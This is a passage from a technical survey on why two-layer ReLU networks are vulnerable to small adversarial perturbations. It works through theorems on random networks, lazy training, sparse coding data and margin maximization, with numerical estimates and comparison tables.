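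In a ReLU network, however, the gradient changes whenever the step switches a neuron on or off. At $d=10{,}000$, a step of length 2 changes each neuron's input by about 0.02, while the inputs are typically about 1 in size. Roughly 0.6% of the neurons switch, and the gradient changes by about a tenth of its length. This estimate treats the step as independent of the weights, but a step along the gradient depends on all of them. How a proof handles this dependence largely determines which network widths it covers.

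Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks whose width grows with $d$ but is a vanishing fraction of it. Because there are so few random weight vectors relative to the dimension, they are nearly orthogonal and cannot cancel each other, so the gradient's length stays above a constant throughout a ball around $x$. Gradient flow on the input then moves the output towards zero at a steady rate, and the sign flips within a distance of $\tilde O(\|x\|/\sqrt d)$. The theorem holds for any fixed nonzero input, and so for most inputs from any distribution, including distributions for which a robust classifier exists. Some earlier explanations relied instead on properties of the data, such as the fact that most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the boundary of any classifier that uses both labels often.

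*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example when the random network is wide. The proof shows that the gradient stays nearly constant in all directions around $x$ at once, by checking a fine grid of perturbations and then bounding how much the gradient can change between grid points. For ReLU, this requires a width between about $d\log^2 d$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. The lower limit is needed because a tiny move between grid points might switch as many as $4d$ neurons, which is harmless only if the network has many more. The upper limit comes from the grid, which must become finer as the width grows.

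At $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, the lower limit is about 850,000 neurons and the upper limit about 9,000, so the theorem as stated covers no width. A modified proof would allow any exponent below $1/2$. Simulations suggest that the effect appears at much smaller $d$ and $m$. With both above 50, a gradient step flipped the sign in all 10,000 samples, but the search allowed steps up to a length of about 14, twice the length of the input at $d=50$. The average step needed is more informative, because it stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $m$ grew, while the inputs got longer.

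Neither width limit is necessary. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that one gradient step finds an adversarial example for any width that grows with $d$, however slowly or quickly. Their proof splits each weight vector into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along $x$ determines whether the neuron is on, so the perpendicular part is still random once we know which neurons contribute to the gradient. This lets them track the output along the gradient direction without controlling it in every other direction.

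For ReLU and very large $d$ and $m$, their limiting formula gives a 68% probability that a step of length 1 flips the sign, rising to 95% for length 2 and 99.7% for length 3. For the probability to reach 100% in the limit, the step length must grow with $d$, however slowly. The guarantee is weaker at finite sizes, where their explicit bound on the failure probability includes a term equal to 0.4 times an unspecified constant at $d=m=10{,}000$.

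The order of this radius can't be improved much. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that even for a random linear classifier, flipping the sign typically takes a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. They and others have extended the result to random networks with more layers.

For ReLU, the attacker needs to know the sign of the output but not the input itself. Bubeck and colleagues note that the fixed direction $u=\sum_j v_jw_j$ would work in place of the gradient. The step has to be only about $\sqrt2$ times as long, because $u$ includes contributions from both active and inactive neurons.

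### Weights that stay near their starting values

Trained weights are not random, and Wang and colleagues made this objection to the results above: they do not explain why a network that has learned to classify well should be fragile. Their own theorem covers training in the lazy regime. They scale the inputs to length 1 and give the initial weights variance 1 per coordinate, which leaves the function unchanged, but the weight vectors now have length about $\sqrt d$. The output weights stay fixed. Training may move each hidden weight vector by at most

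$$\|w_j-w_{j,0}\|\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m},$$

where $w_{j,0}$ is its starting value and the constant $C_0$ does not depend on $m$ or $d$. With $C_0=10$, $m=100{,}000$ and $d=784$, this is about 0.03, compared with an initial length of 28.

For any fixed input, with high probability over the initialization, one gradient step of length $O(1/\sqrt d)$ flips the output's sign for every network within these limits. The result therefore holds for any labels, loss or training algorithm, including adversarial training. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the output's sign, so the theorem also covers any rescaled copy of a network near initialization.

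The theorem implies a bound on robust accuracy. Suppose it fails at a given input with probability at most $\gamma$. Then the expected share of inputs at which it fails is at most $\gamma$, and by Markov's inequality the share exceeds 10% with probability at most $10\gamma$. So with probability at least $1-10\gamma$, at least 90% of inputs have a nearby point with the opposite predicted label, and one of the two predictions is wrong. With the same probability, every network near initialization therefore has robust accuracy of at most 10% at a radius of $\tilde O(1/\sqrt d)$, for any data distribution on the unit sphere.

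The proof shows that training leaves the input gradient large even if it fits the labels. Moving every weight vector by $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes the output by at most $C_0$, which can be enough to fit the labels. The initial gradient has length about $0.7\sqrt d$, and the movement changes it directly by at most $C_0$. The movement can also switch neurons on or off, but only those whose input was within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero. These are about $C_0\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons, too few to cancel the rest. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$. Since it also changes little over a short step, a step of order $1/\sqrt d$ is enough to flip the sign of an output of constant size.

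The width must lie between $d^{2.4}$ and about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Ignoring constants, such a width exists only when $d$ exceeds about three million. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the lower limit is nearly nine million neurons.

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on much smaller networks. They trained networks with widths $m$ from 1,000 to 100,000 on MNIST 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The smallest gradient step that changed a prediction, divided by the input's norm, shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, as predicted. Larger values of $C_0$ gave somewhat more robust networks.

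They then used adversarial training, with a PGD attack, and moved the weights back inside the permitted region after each update. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$. At 784 pixels this is 18% of the input's length, so at such sizes the constant 5 matters as much as the $1/\sqrt d$ rate. They also varied the permitted movement with the perturbation fixed at 0.2. Robust accuracy dropped quickly to zero when the permitted movement was below about $25/\sqrt m$, but slightly above that the networks resisted every PGD attack. For 1,000 neurons the threshold is 0.8, or 3% of a weight vector's initial length. A PGD attack can't certify robustness, and the digits 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, but the sudden change suggests that the limit on movement kept the more restricted networks fragile.

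### Whether training removes the initial fragility

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) compare an untrained network with networks trained in several ways on the same task. The task is regression on a quadratic target $x^\top Bx$, shifted to have mean zero, with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The network's width grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$. They measure fragility by the mean squared length of the network's gradient, $\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, divided by the same quantity for the target. A value of 1 means the network is as steep as the target on average.

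For full training, they used neurons that square their input, because stochastic gradient descent then provably finds the best approximation of $B$ that $m$ neurons can represent. The fragility and the test error, measured as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, add up to 1. The sum is also 1 when one trains only the output weights of a network with very many neurons per input dimension. The same is true of the tangent model, the linear model of the lazy regime, if $B$ is a multiple of the identity and one leaves out the initial function.

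Dohmatob and Bietti call this a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. I don't see it as a problem for accurate classifiers. A network that always outputs zero has fragility 0 and error 1, so the sum shows only that a network takes on the target's slope as it learns the target.

Their result on initialization is more relevant here. The lazy model is the initial random function plus a trained correction. According to their theorem for squared activations, including the initial function leaves the test error unchanged but adds the full fragility of the untrained network to that of the trained one. This addition is large when the initial weights are large compared with $B$. Their simulations with $d=450$ agree.

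The two parts of this theorem can't both be true of one fully fitted function. For $m\ge d$ the test error tends to zero, so the trained function must approach the target. Two quadratic functions that agree on Gaussian inputs have the same coefficients and therefore the same gradient, so a fully fitted function can't be more fragile than the target. In this model the correction can cancel the initial function exactly, so large initial weights can add lasting fragility only if training stops before that happens. Dohmatob and Bietti's analysis of training only the output weights fits this account. In their analysis, a penalty on the change in the weights, which stands in for early stopping, leaves part of the initial function in place and increases both error and fragility. The effect disappears without the penalty.

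The limit on movement in the lazy-training theorem prevents cancellation in a similar way. In Wang and colleagues' scaling, the initial ReLU function contains the linear part $\frac12u\cdot x$, with $u=\sum_jv_jw_j$ as before. This part accounts for about half of the squared gradient, and moving each $w_j$ by $-v_ju$ removes it. Since $u$ has length about $\sqrt d$, each neuron must move by about $\sqrt d/\sqrt m$, which for large $d$ is more than the fixed constant $C_0$ allows. At 784 pixels this rough estimate is $28/\sqrt m$, close to the observed threshold of $25/\sqrt m$. That experiment used only one value of $d$, so the agreement may be partly luck.

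A movement of $\sqrt d/\sqrt m$ is still tiny compared with the initial length $\sqrt d$, about 0.3% of it with 100,000 neurons, so the linear approximation that defines the lazy regime can remain accurate. The theorem excludes robust networks only within a particular distance of a particular random start. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) goes further than the proof when it takes the theorem to imply that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. The kernel lower bound for sparse coding data does not limit movement, but it applies only to that data and its own radius. The lazy-training theorem does cast doubt on some convergence proofs for adversarial training near initialization, which assume that a robust network exists there.

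Networks trained without any limit on how far their weights move can also be fragile. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image to length 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. This distance matches their theorem's prediction for random weights up to a modest factor, but the match doesn't show that the initialization caused the fragility.

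In Dohmatob and Bietti's model of full training, the trained network's slope depends on $B$ and the width, and no longer on the random start. Training makes the network steeper than it was at initialization if the target is large compared with the initial function, and flatter if the target is small. Once the weights have turned towards directions in the data, an explanation of fragility has to start from the features the network has learned.

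## Why does clean training on sparse data leave almost no robust accuracy?

On sparse coding data, clean training gives each neuron one useful feature plus small amounts of all the others. These small amounts hardly affect the output on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make their effects add up. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network trained this way has almost no robust accuracy, even though a robust network of the same form exists.

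### The network and the theorem

Their network consists of $m$ pairs of ReLU neurons. The two neurons in a pair share a weight vector $w_i$ but use it with opposite signs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x-b)-\max(0,\;-w_i\cdot x-b)\big].$$

A pair outputs zero when $|w_i\cdot x|\le b$. Otherwise it outputs $w_i\cdot x$ with its magnitude reduced by $b$. Flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of both the output and the true label. The output weights stay fixed at $+1$ and $-1$, so training changes only the vectors $w_i$. The robust network for this data has the same form, with each weight vector pointing along a single dictionary vector.

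The number of pairs is $m=d^{1+c_0}$ for a small constant $c_0>0$, or about 25,000 when $d=10{,}000$ and $c_0=0.1$. Training starts from random Gaussian weights so small that the final weights are far larger, which takes the network out of the lazy regime. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the bias $b$ by hand as the weights grow, instead of training it by gradient descent, so that weak signals still don't switch a pair on. They also add Gaussian noise to each neuron's input just before the ReLU. Averaged over this noise, the neuron's response is smooth, which makes the gradients easier to control. The training objective is the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights.

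Theorem 5.1 covers clean training of this network with a small enough step size $\eta$ and at least polynomially many examples in $d$. After about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps, the clean error is $o(1)$, but the robust error is $1-o(1)$ at a perturbation radius that the robust network can withstand. So as $d$ grows, the network classifies nearly every fresh example correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify nearly every one. A classifier that always gave the same label would do better against this attacker, with a robust accuracy of about one half.

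Neither more training nor more data helps. The theorem still holds after a number of steps that exceeds every fixed power of $d$. It also holds when gradient descent uses the true data distribution instead of a finite sample, so overfitting can't be the cause. The proof guarantees high clean accuracy at only 99% of the iterations, so clean accuracy could briefly drop at the rest.

### How neurons specialize

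At the start of training, each weight vector points in a random direction and has a small component along every dictionary vector. Some of these components are larger than others by chance, and the proof shows that these differences determine what most of the important neurons learn.

The width is slightly more than $d$ so that there are enough such differences. The probability that a Gaussian component exceeds $a\sqrt{\ln d}$ standard deviations is about $d^{-a^2/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $a$ is chosen so that this probability is $d^{-(1+c_0/2)}$, then about $d^{c_0/2}$ of the $d^{1+c_0}$ pairs are this well aligned with any given dictionary vector, and a given pair is this well aligned with only $d^{-c_0/2}$ dictionary vectors on average. The first number grows with $d$ and the second shrinks to zero, so for large $d$ every dictionary vector has some pairs that start well aligned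 with it, and few pairs start well aligned with two. Both numbers change extremely slowly. At $d=10{,}000$ and $c_0=0.1$ they are about 1.6 and 0.6, so the clean separation in the proof would not be visible at that size.

To see how a head start grows, consider what one training example does to a pair. If the pair is off, the loss has no gradient with respect to $w_i$ and nothing happens. If the pair is on, gradient descent changes $w_i$ by

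$$\eta\,s\,y\,x,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}.$$

The factor $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small for examples that the network already classifies with a large margin.

Early in training, $b$ is high enough that a random combination of small components rarely exceeds it. But a pair unusually well aligned with $M_j$ switches on when an input contains $M_j$ with a large coefficient. The update then moves $w_i$ along $y z_j M_j$. Since $z_j$ contributes $w^*_j z_j$ to the sum that determines the label, $y$ agrees with the sign of $w^*_j z_j$ more often than not, so the average update points along $w^*_j M_j$. If the initial alignment has the same sign as $w^*_j$, it grows, and the pair begins to respond to smaller coefficients of $M_j$. An alignment with the opposite sign shrinks. Meanwhile, the rising bias keeps the pair from responding to dictionary vectors it is only ordinarily aligned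 with.

A rough count gives the speed of this process once the pair responds to all inputs that contain $M_j$. About a fraction $k/d$ of inputs do. On those inputs, $z_j$ is typically around $1/\sqrt k$, and it tilts the label in its favour by about the same amount, because the other active coefficients add up to something of constant size. The average push along $M_j$ is therefore

$$\frac kd\cdot\frac1{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt k}=\frac1d$$

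per unit of step size. To reach constant length the weight vector needs about $d/\eta$ steps, close to the $d^{1.01}/\eta$ in the theorem.

If training did nothing else, the trained network would be close to the robust network. Each important pair would detect one dictionary vector and stay inactive when that vector is absent.

### Where the dense mixture comes from

The update contains the whole input, however, including about $k-1$ dictionary vectors besides the one that switched the pair on. These don't cancel over many examples, even though their coefficients are as often positive as negative, because the update multiplies each input by its label.

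Take the component of the update along $Mw^*$, the direction of the linear classifier that separates the noise-free data. The label there is the sign of $(Mw^*)\cdot x=w^*\cdot z$, so

$$(Mw^*)\cdot(\eta\,s\,y\,x)=\eta\,s\,y\,(w^*\cdot z)=\eta\,s\,|w^*\cdot z|\;\ge\;0.$$

When the inputs have no noise, every example that switches a pair on pushes the pair's weight vector towards $Mw^*$, whichever dictionary vector the pair has specialized in. Noise makes some examples push the other way, but the average push is still towards $Mw^*$ because $Mw^*$ still correlates with the label.

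The same kind of count as before gives the size of the effect. Consider a pair that has specialized in $M_j$, and some other dictionary vector $M_l$. The pair is on for a fraction $k/d$ of inputs, and a fraction $k/d$ of those also contain $M_l$. On these, the label agrees slightly with the sign of $w^*_l z_l$, and the average push along $M_l$ is

$$\frac kd\cdot\frac kd\cdot\frac1{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt k}=\frac k{d^2}.$$

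This is smaller than the push along $M_j$ by a factor of $k/d$. The factor $s$ affects both pushes, so their ratio stays about the same as the loss falls. A specialized weight vector therefore ends up, apart from its overall scale, with the form

$$w_i\;\approx\;\pm M_j+\frac kd\sum_{l\ne j}w^*_l M_l,$$

where the sign in front of $M_j$ is that of $w^*_j$. The sum is the dense mixture, a small component along all the dictionary vectors at once. Theorem 5.2 establishes this structure for the trained network, with mixture coefficients of order $k/d$.

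For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=27$, each coefficient in the mixture is about 0.0027. There are nearly 10,000 of them, so the mixture has length $0.0027\times100=0.27$, compared with 1 for the main feature. It makes up about 7% of the weight vector's squared length. A plot of the weight vector's components along the dictionary would show one tall spike and many small values that look like noise, but their signs follow $w^*$.

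Gradient descent keeps the mixture because it slightly increases the network's margins on clean data. On an ordinary input, the mixture adds $\frac kd(w^*\cdot z)$ to the signal of each active pair. With about $k$ active pairs, the total is $k^2/d$ times a number of constant size, always with the correct sign. In the example, this is about 7% of the output.

### How small a perturbation flips the output

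An attacker can exploit the mixture by moving the input against $Mw^*$. Suppose that the label is $+1$, and take the perturbation

$$\delta=-r\,\frac{Mw^*}{\|Mw^*\|},$$

where $\|Mw^*\|$ is of order $\sqrt d$. Its inner product with the mixture in one weight vector is

$$-r\,\frac kd\,\|Mw^*\|\;\approx\;-\frac{rk}{\sqrt d}.$$

About $k$ pairs are active, if we count one per dictionary vector in the input, and each of them shifts by this amount in the same harmful direction. The output falls by about $rk^2/\sqrt d$. It started at a value of constant order, so it reaches zero near

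$$r\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{k^2}.$$

This heuristic agrees with Theorem E.1, the full version of the robustness bound, up to small factors.

The main features contribute much less to the attack. The perturbation has a component of only about $r/\sqrt d$ along any one dictionary vector, so it shifts a pair that has no mixture by only that amount, $k$ times less than before. A perturbation in this direction would need $r$ of order $\sqrt d/k$ to flip the output of a network of pure features. In the example this is 3.7, several times the length of the input.

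The thresholds don't protect the network either. At the critical radius, each pair's signal changes by only about $1/k$ (0.04 in the example), far below the threshold of order $1/\sqrt k$, so the pairs that were off stay off. But the active pairs have already passed their thresholds, so any change in their input reaches the output directly.

This weakness cannot be detected from clean data, because ordinary inputs vary very little along $Mw^*/\|Mw^*\|$. They have length of constant order and are spread over many directions, so their component along this one is only about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01. The attack moves the input by about 0.13 in this direction, roughly 13 times as far. A response to this direction that contributes 7% of the output on ordinary inputs then grows to roughly the size of the whole ordinary output.

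The next table compares the heuristic radius after clean training with the best achievable one, of order $1/\sqrt k$, for $d=10{,}000$, ignoring all constants.

| Sparsity | $k$ | After clean training, $\sqrt d/k^2$ | Best achievable, $1/\sqrt k$ | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $d^{1/3}$ | 22 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 1.0 |
| $d^{0.36}$ | 27 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| $d^{0.40}$ | 40 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 2.5 |
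| $d^{0.45}$ | 63 | 0.025 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| $d^{0.49}$ | 91 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 8.7 |

The gap disappears at $k=d^{1/3}$, where $\sqrt d/k^2$ and $1/\sqrt k$ are equal. When $k$ pairs are active, their main features contribute a vector of length about $\sqrt k$ to the network's input gradient. Their mixtures all point the same way and contribute a vector of length about $k^2/\sqrt d$, so they dominate the gradient only when $k$ is above $d^{1/3}$. For sparser data, an attacker does better by changing the coefficients that are actually present, and those attacks also work against the best possible classifier. Theorem E.1 therefore requires $k$ to be above about $d^{1/3}$. Clean training on sparser data may well produce a network whose $\ell_2$ robustness is of the best possible order.

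At the other end of the range, as $k$ approaches $\sqrt d$, the radius after clean training approaches $1/\sqrt d$, which is the radius of the linear classifier $Mw^*$. The network is then about as fragile as this linear classifier, even though its nonlinear neurons each detect a separate feature.

For the sparsity in the main text, $k=d^{0.36}$, the theorem implies little about networks of realistic size. The ratio in the last column, $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, is then $d^{0.04}$, which reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{25}$. At $d=10{,}000$ the ratio is 1.4, which is smaller than the constants left out of the heuristic, so one can't conclude that the trained network would be noticeably worse than the best one. At $k=d^{0.49}$ the predicted gap is large enough to matter, but the comparison is only with the network built by hand, because Allen-Zhu and Li's proof that adversarial training achieves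 a larger $\ell_2$ radius covers only $k$ from $d^{0.3334}$ to $d^{0.3999}$.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the same estimate gives a wider gap. If the dictionary vectors are the coordinate axes and every coordinate is shifted by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the mixture in each active pair contributes a shift of $\frac kd\cdot d\,\varepsilon=k\varepsilon$, and the $k$ active pairs together change the output by $k^2\varepsilon$. The output flips near $\varepsilon=1/k^2$, whereas the thresholded network tolerates changes of order $1/k$. For $k=27$, these thresholds are about 0.0014 and 0.037. Their ratio is $k$, so in this norm the gap doesn't require $k>d^{1/3}$.

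### Why one perturbation works on many inputs and networks

The harmful direction $Mw^*$ does not depend on the input, so the attacker only has to choose its sign, subtracting it from inputs with label $+1$ and adding it to inputs with label $-1$. A single fixed vector can therefore flip the predictions for nearly all inputs of one class, and its negative can do the same for the other class. Different inputs activate different pairs, but every specialized pair contains the mixture, so it matters little which pairs are active.

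The trained network's harmful direction doesn't depend on the random initialization. In two networks trained from different starting weights, different neurons come to detect a given dictionary vector, but the mixtures in both networks point along $Mw^*$ because this direction comes from the relation between inputs and labels. A perturbation computed on one network will usually work on the other. Engineers call this transfer and have often observed it in image classifiers. An untrained network's fixed harmful direction does not transfer, because it comes from that network's random weights and is nearly orthogonal to the direction for another random network.

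An attacker could find a good direction without seeing any trained network, by averaging $yx$ over labelled examples. When the classes are equally common, this average is half the difference between the two class averages. By the earlier count, the average of $y z_j$ is of order $w^*_j/d$, so the average of $yx$ points roughly along $Mw^*$. With about $d$ examples, its random error is comparable to the signal. The error shrinks with more examples, so a few times $d$ should be enough for a useful estimate.

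The account also predicts that, in real networks, the input gradient of a clean-trained network will have a dense part that a more robust network's gradient lacks. Consistent with this, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports sparser input gradients in adversarially trained ResNet18 image classifiers than in clean-trained ones.

### How much depends on the assumptions

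The result may depend on three features of the set-up that are unusual in practice: an orthogonal dictionary, a bias set by a schedule, and output weights that never change.

The orthogonal dictionary is probably the least worrying assumption. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for simplicity and say their results extend to dictionaries that are only nearly orthogonal. It also makes the negative result more striking, because a neuron could detect one dictionary vector without responding to the others, yet training still adds the mixture. If the vectors overlapped heavily, the data alone would make some mixing unavoidable.

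The scheduled bias is a more serious departure, since it sets by hand what gradient descent would otherwise have to learn. But it probably makes the network more robust. In the count above, the mixture coefficient $k/d$ was the fraction of inputs on which the pair is on. A lower bias would leave pairs on for more inputs, including many without their own dictionary vector, and each of those inputs would push the weights further towards $Mw^*$. A pair that was on half the time would accumulate a mixture far longer than its main feature. The robust network built by hand uses thresholds of the same kind, so these thresholds can't be what makes the trained network fragile. The theorem leaves open whether gradient descent would find suitable biases if it had to train them.

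Fixed output weights simplify the proof, but the sign argument holds without them. If a pair has output weight $v_i$, gradient descent pushes $w_i$ along $v_i\,Mw^*$. The network also multiplies the pair's response by $v_i$, so the mixture's contribution to the output is proportional to $v_i^2$, which is never negative. Mixtures in pairs with positive and negative output weights therefore reinforce each other. Training the output weights could change how much each pair counts, but it would not make the mixtures cancel as long as no pair's weight becomes zero. This argument covers only the direction of the gradient, and a complete proof would also have to control how both layers grow together.

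*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), which extends the sparse coding analysis to pre-trained networks, identifies sparsity as the key assumption. If all the features were active in every input, they would all contribute to the adversarial loss, and there would be no need to separate them inside the neurons. The paper treats the choice of activation function and the number of layers as much less important. It suggests, but does not prove, that the analysis could extend to other activation functions that screen out noise, and to deeper networks, since extra layers should do no harm if the first layer's features are pure.

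The label rule carries more weight than it may seem to. Suppose that only $q$ of the $d$ dictionary vectors matter for the label, and not all of them as in the theorem. The mixture then has $q$ components instead of $d$, and only about $kq/d$ relevant pairs are active on a typical input. The output is smaller too, of order $\sqrt{q/d}$. Repeating the estimate gives a fragile radius of

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{k^2}\cdot\frac dq,$$

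while the best achievable radius remains around $1/\sqrt k$. With $d=10{,}000$, $k=91$ and $q=1{,}000$, the fragile radius rises from 0.012 to 0.12, and the gap in the last row of the table is gone. Under these assumptions, clean training is dangerous when the label depends on a very large number of features, each of which carries a little information about it. Whether photographs of cats and dogs are like that is an empirical question that the theorem cannot answer.

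## Why can maximizing the margin produce a fragile network?

The proof for sparse coding data follows the weights step by step from a random start, while other work looks only at where training ends. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training turns its weights towards solutions to the problem of finding the smallest weights that keep every example correct by a fixed margin. For a linear classifier, solving this problem also gives the most robust boundary. But Vardi and colleagues proved that for two-layer ReLU networks, the solutions can all be fragile.

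### Where gradient flow ends up

A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous: multiplying all its parameters $\theta$, biases included, by $\alpha>0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^2$. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up $\theta$ always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing during training. The sign of the output, and therefore the network's robustness, depends only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$.

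Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, identified this direction for gradient flow with the logistic loss or the exponential loss $e^{-q}$. Their theorem applies from any moment at which the losses of the $n$ examples add up to less than the loss of a single example with output zero. This threshold is $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss, and below it no example can be misclassified. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of

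$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

KKT stands for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker. A parameter vector is a KKT point if it satisfies the constraints and there are numbers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ whenever }\ y_i f_\theta(x_i)>1.$$

A rough argument shows where these conditions come from. With the exponential loss, gradient flow moves the weights along the sum of the vectors $y_i\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, each multiplied by $e^{-y_i f_\theta(x_i)}$. Once the direction of the weights has settled, they can only grow in that direction, so $\theta$ must be proportional to this sum. The exponential factors correspond to the $\lambda_i$. If the smallest value of $y_i f_\theta(x_i)$ is 50 and another example has 55, the second example's factor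 is $e^{-5}$ times the first's, which is less than 1%. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin contribute to the sum.

For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li needed a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) extended the result to ReLU networks trained with a constant step size, with or without random batches. They assume that the smallest margin, divided by the appropriate power of the weights' length, stays above some positive constant. Then the direction of the weights approaches the set of KKT points, though it may not settle on any one of them.

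### Margin in the weights and distance in the inputs

The word "margin" here refers to the size of the output relative to the size of the weights. For a two-layer network, the normalized margin is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\frac{y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Finding the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints is the same as maximizing $\bar\gamma$, because the shortest such weight vector in a given direction has squared length $1/\bar\gamma$. Robustness instead depends on the distance from an example to the nearest input with the opposite predicted label.

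For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, maximizing the margin also maximizes the distance from the closest example to the decision boundary. If the smallest value of $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ is 1, that distance is $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest weights give the largest distance. For a two-layer network, the weight norm gives only a lower bound on the distance. The network's output can't change by more than $\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|$ per unit of distance, and this sum is at most $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$, so an example with margin at least 1 is at least $2/\|\theta\|^2$ from the boundary.

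Lyu and Li cited a lower bound of this kind when they suggested that longer training could improve robustness, and they measured noticeable gains in their experiments. But raising the lower bound does not necessarily increase the distance itself. A network with much larger weights can be much more robust, as the following example shows.

The table compares three networks for $d=10{,}000$ and 2,500 orthogonal examples of length 100, half with each label. All three networks output exactly $y_i$ at every example. Multiplying a neuron's $w_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive factor and dividing its $v_j$ by the same factor doesn't change the function, so the table gives the smallest squared weight norm that such rescaling allows.

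| Network | Neurons | Squared weight norm | Distance to boundary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One neuron per example, with thresholds | 2,500 | 5,000 | at least 25 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 2,500 | 50 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The top row is the robust network built by hand, with a bias of $-1$ in every neuron. Vardi and colleagues compare it with the network in the middle row, which has $w_j=x_j/d$, $b_j=0$ and $v_j=y_j$. Without biases, each neuron's input is zero at every other example, so an attacker who starts from a positive example can switch on all 1,250 neurons of the negative class with an arbitrarily small step. Each neuron changes the output very little, but together they flip it at a distance of 2.8. The network in the bottom row adds up each class's examples in a single neuron. It has the smallest weights of the three, and its output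 flips at the shortest distance.

Thresholds add much more to the norm than weights do because the inputs are long. A weight vector of length 0.01 produces a signal of 1 from an input of length 100, whereas a bias of $-1$ adds its full size to the norm. Dropping the thresholds therefore accounts for most of the reduction in the squared norm, from 5,000 to 50. Using one neuron for all the examples of a class then reduces it from 50 to 1.4. The size of the biases is thus only part of the reason the robust network has a larger norm. If a bias with the same effect were a hundred times smaller, that network's squared norm would still be about 110.

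The two-neuron network is also very close to a KKT point. To satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, it needs only small biases and a small component along the other class's examples. With these additions, its distance to the boundary is still 2.

### Why every KKT point is fragile on nearly orthogonal data

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers all KKT points, not just this one. Suppose that the $n$ training examples have length $\sqrt d$, that $|x_i\cdot x_l|\le p$ for every pair, and that each label has at least a share $\beta$ of the examples. Suppose also that

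$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

Then for every KKT point there is a vector $z$, a positive multiple of $u=\sum_i y_i x_i$, with

$$\|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta^2 n}}\right),$$

such that the network misclassifies $x_i-y_iz$ for every training example, with an output of size at least 1.

The proof rests on what the KKT conditions imply for a single neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}\,y_i x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}\,y_i.$$

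Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is on at $x_i$ and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input is exactly zero, $s_{ij}$ can take any value from 0 to 1. So the weight vector of neuron $j$ is $v_j$ times a weighted sum of training examples, where each example's coefficient has the sign of its label.

This gives every neuron a component along $u$. The inner product of $y_i x_i$ with $u$ is $d$ from the example itself, plus cross terms that add up to at most $np$ in size. The condition on $n$ keeps $d-np$ positive, so with $S_j=|v_j|\sum_i\lambda_i s_{ij}$ we get

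$$|w_j\cdot u|\ \ge\ (d-np)\,S_j,$$

and $w_j\cdot u$ has the same sign as $v_j$ (unless $S_j=0$, when the neuron has no weights at all). Now take a positive example and move it along $-u$. The inputs to neurons with positive output weights fall, so these neurons can't raise the output. The inputs to neurons with negative output weights rise, which lowers the output as soon as those neurons are on.

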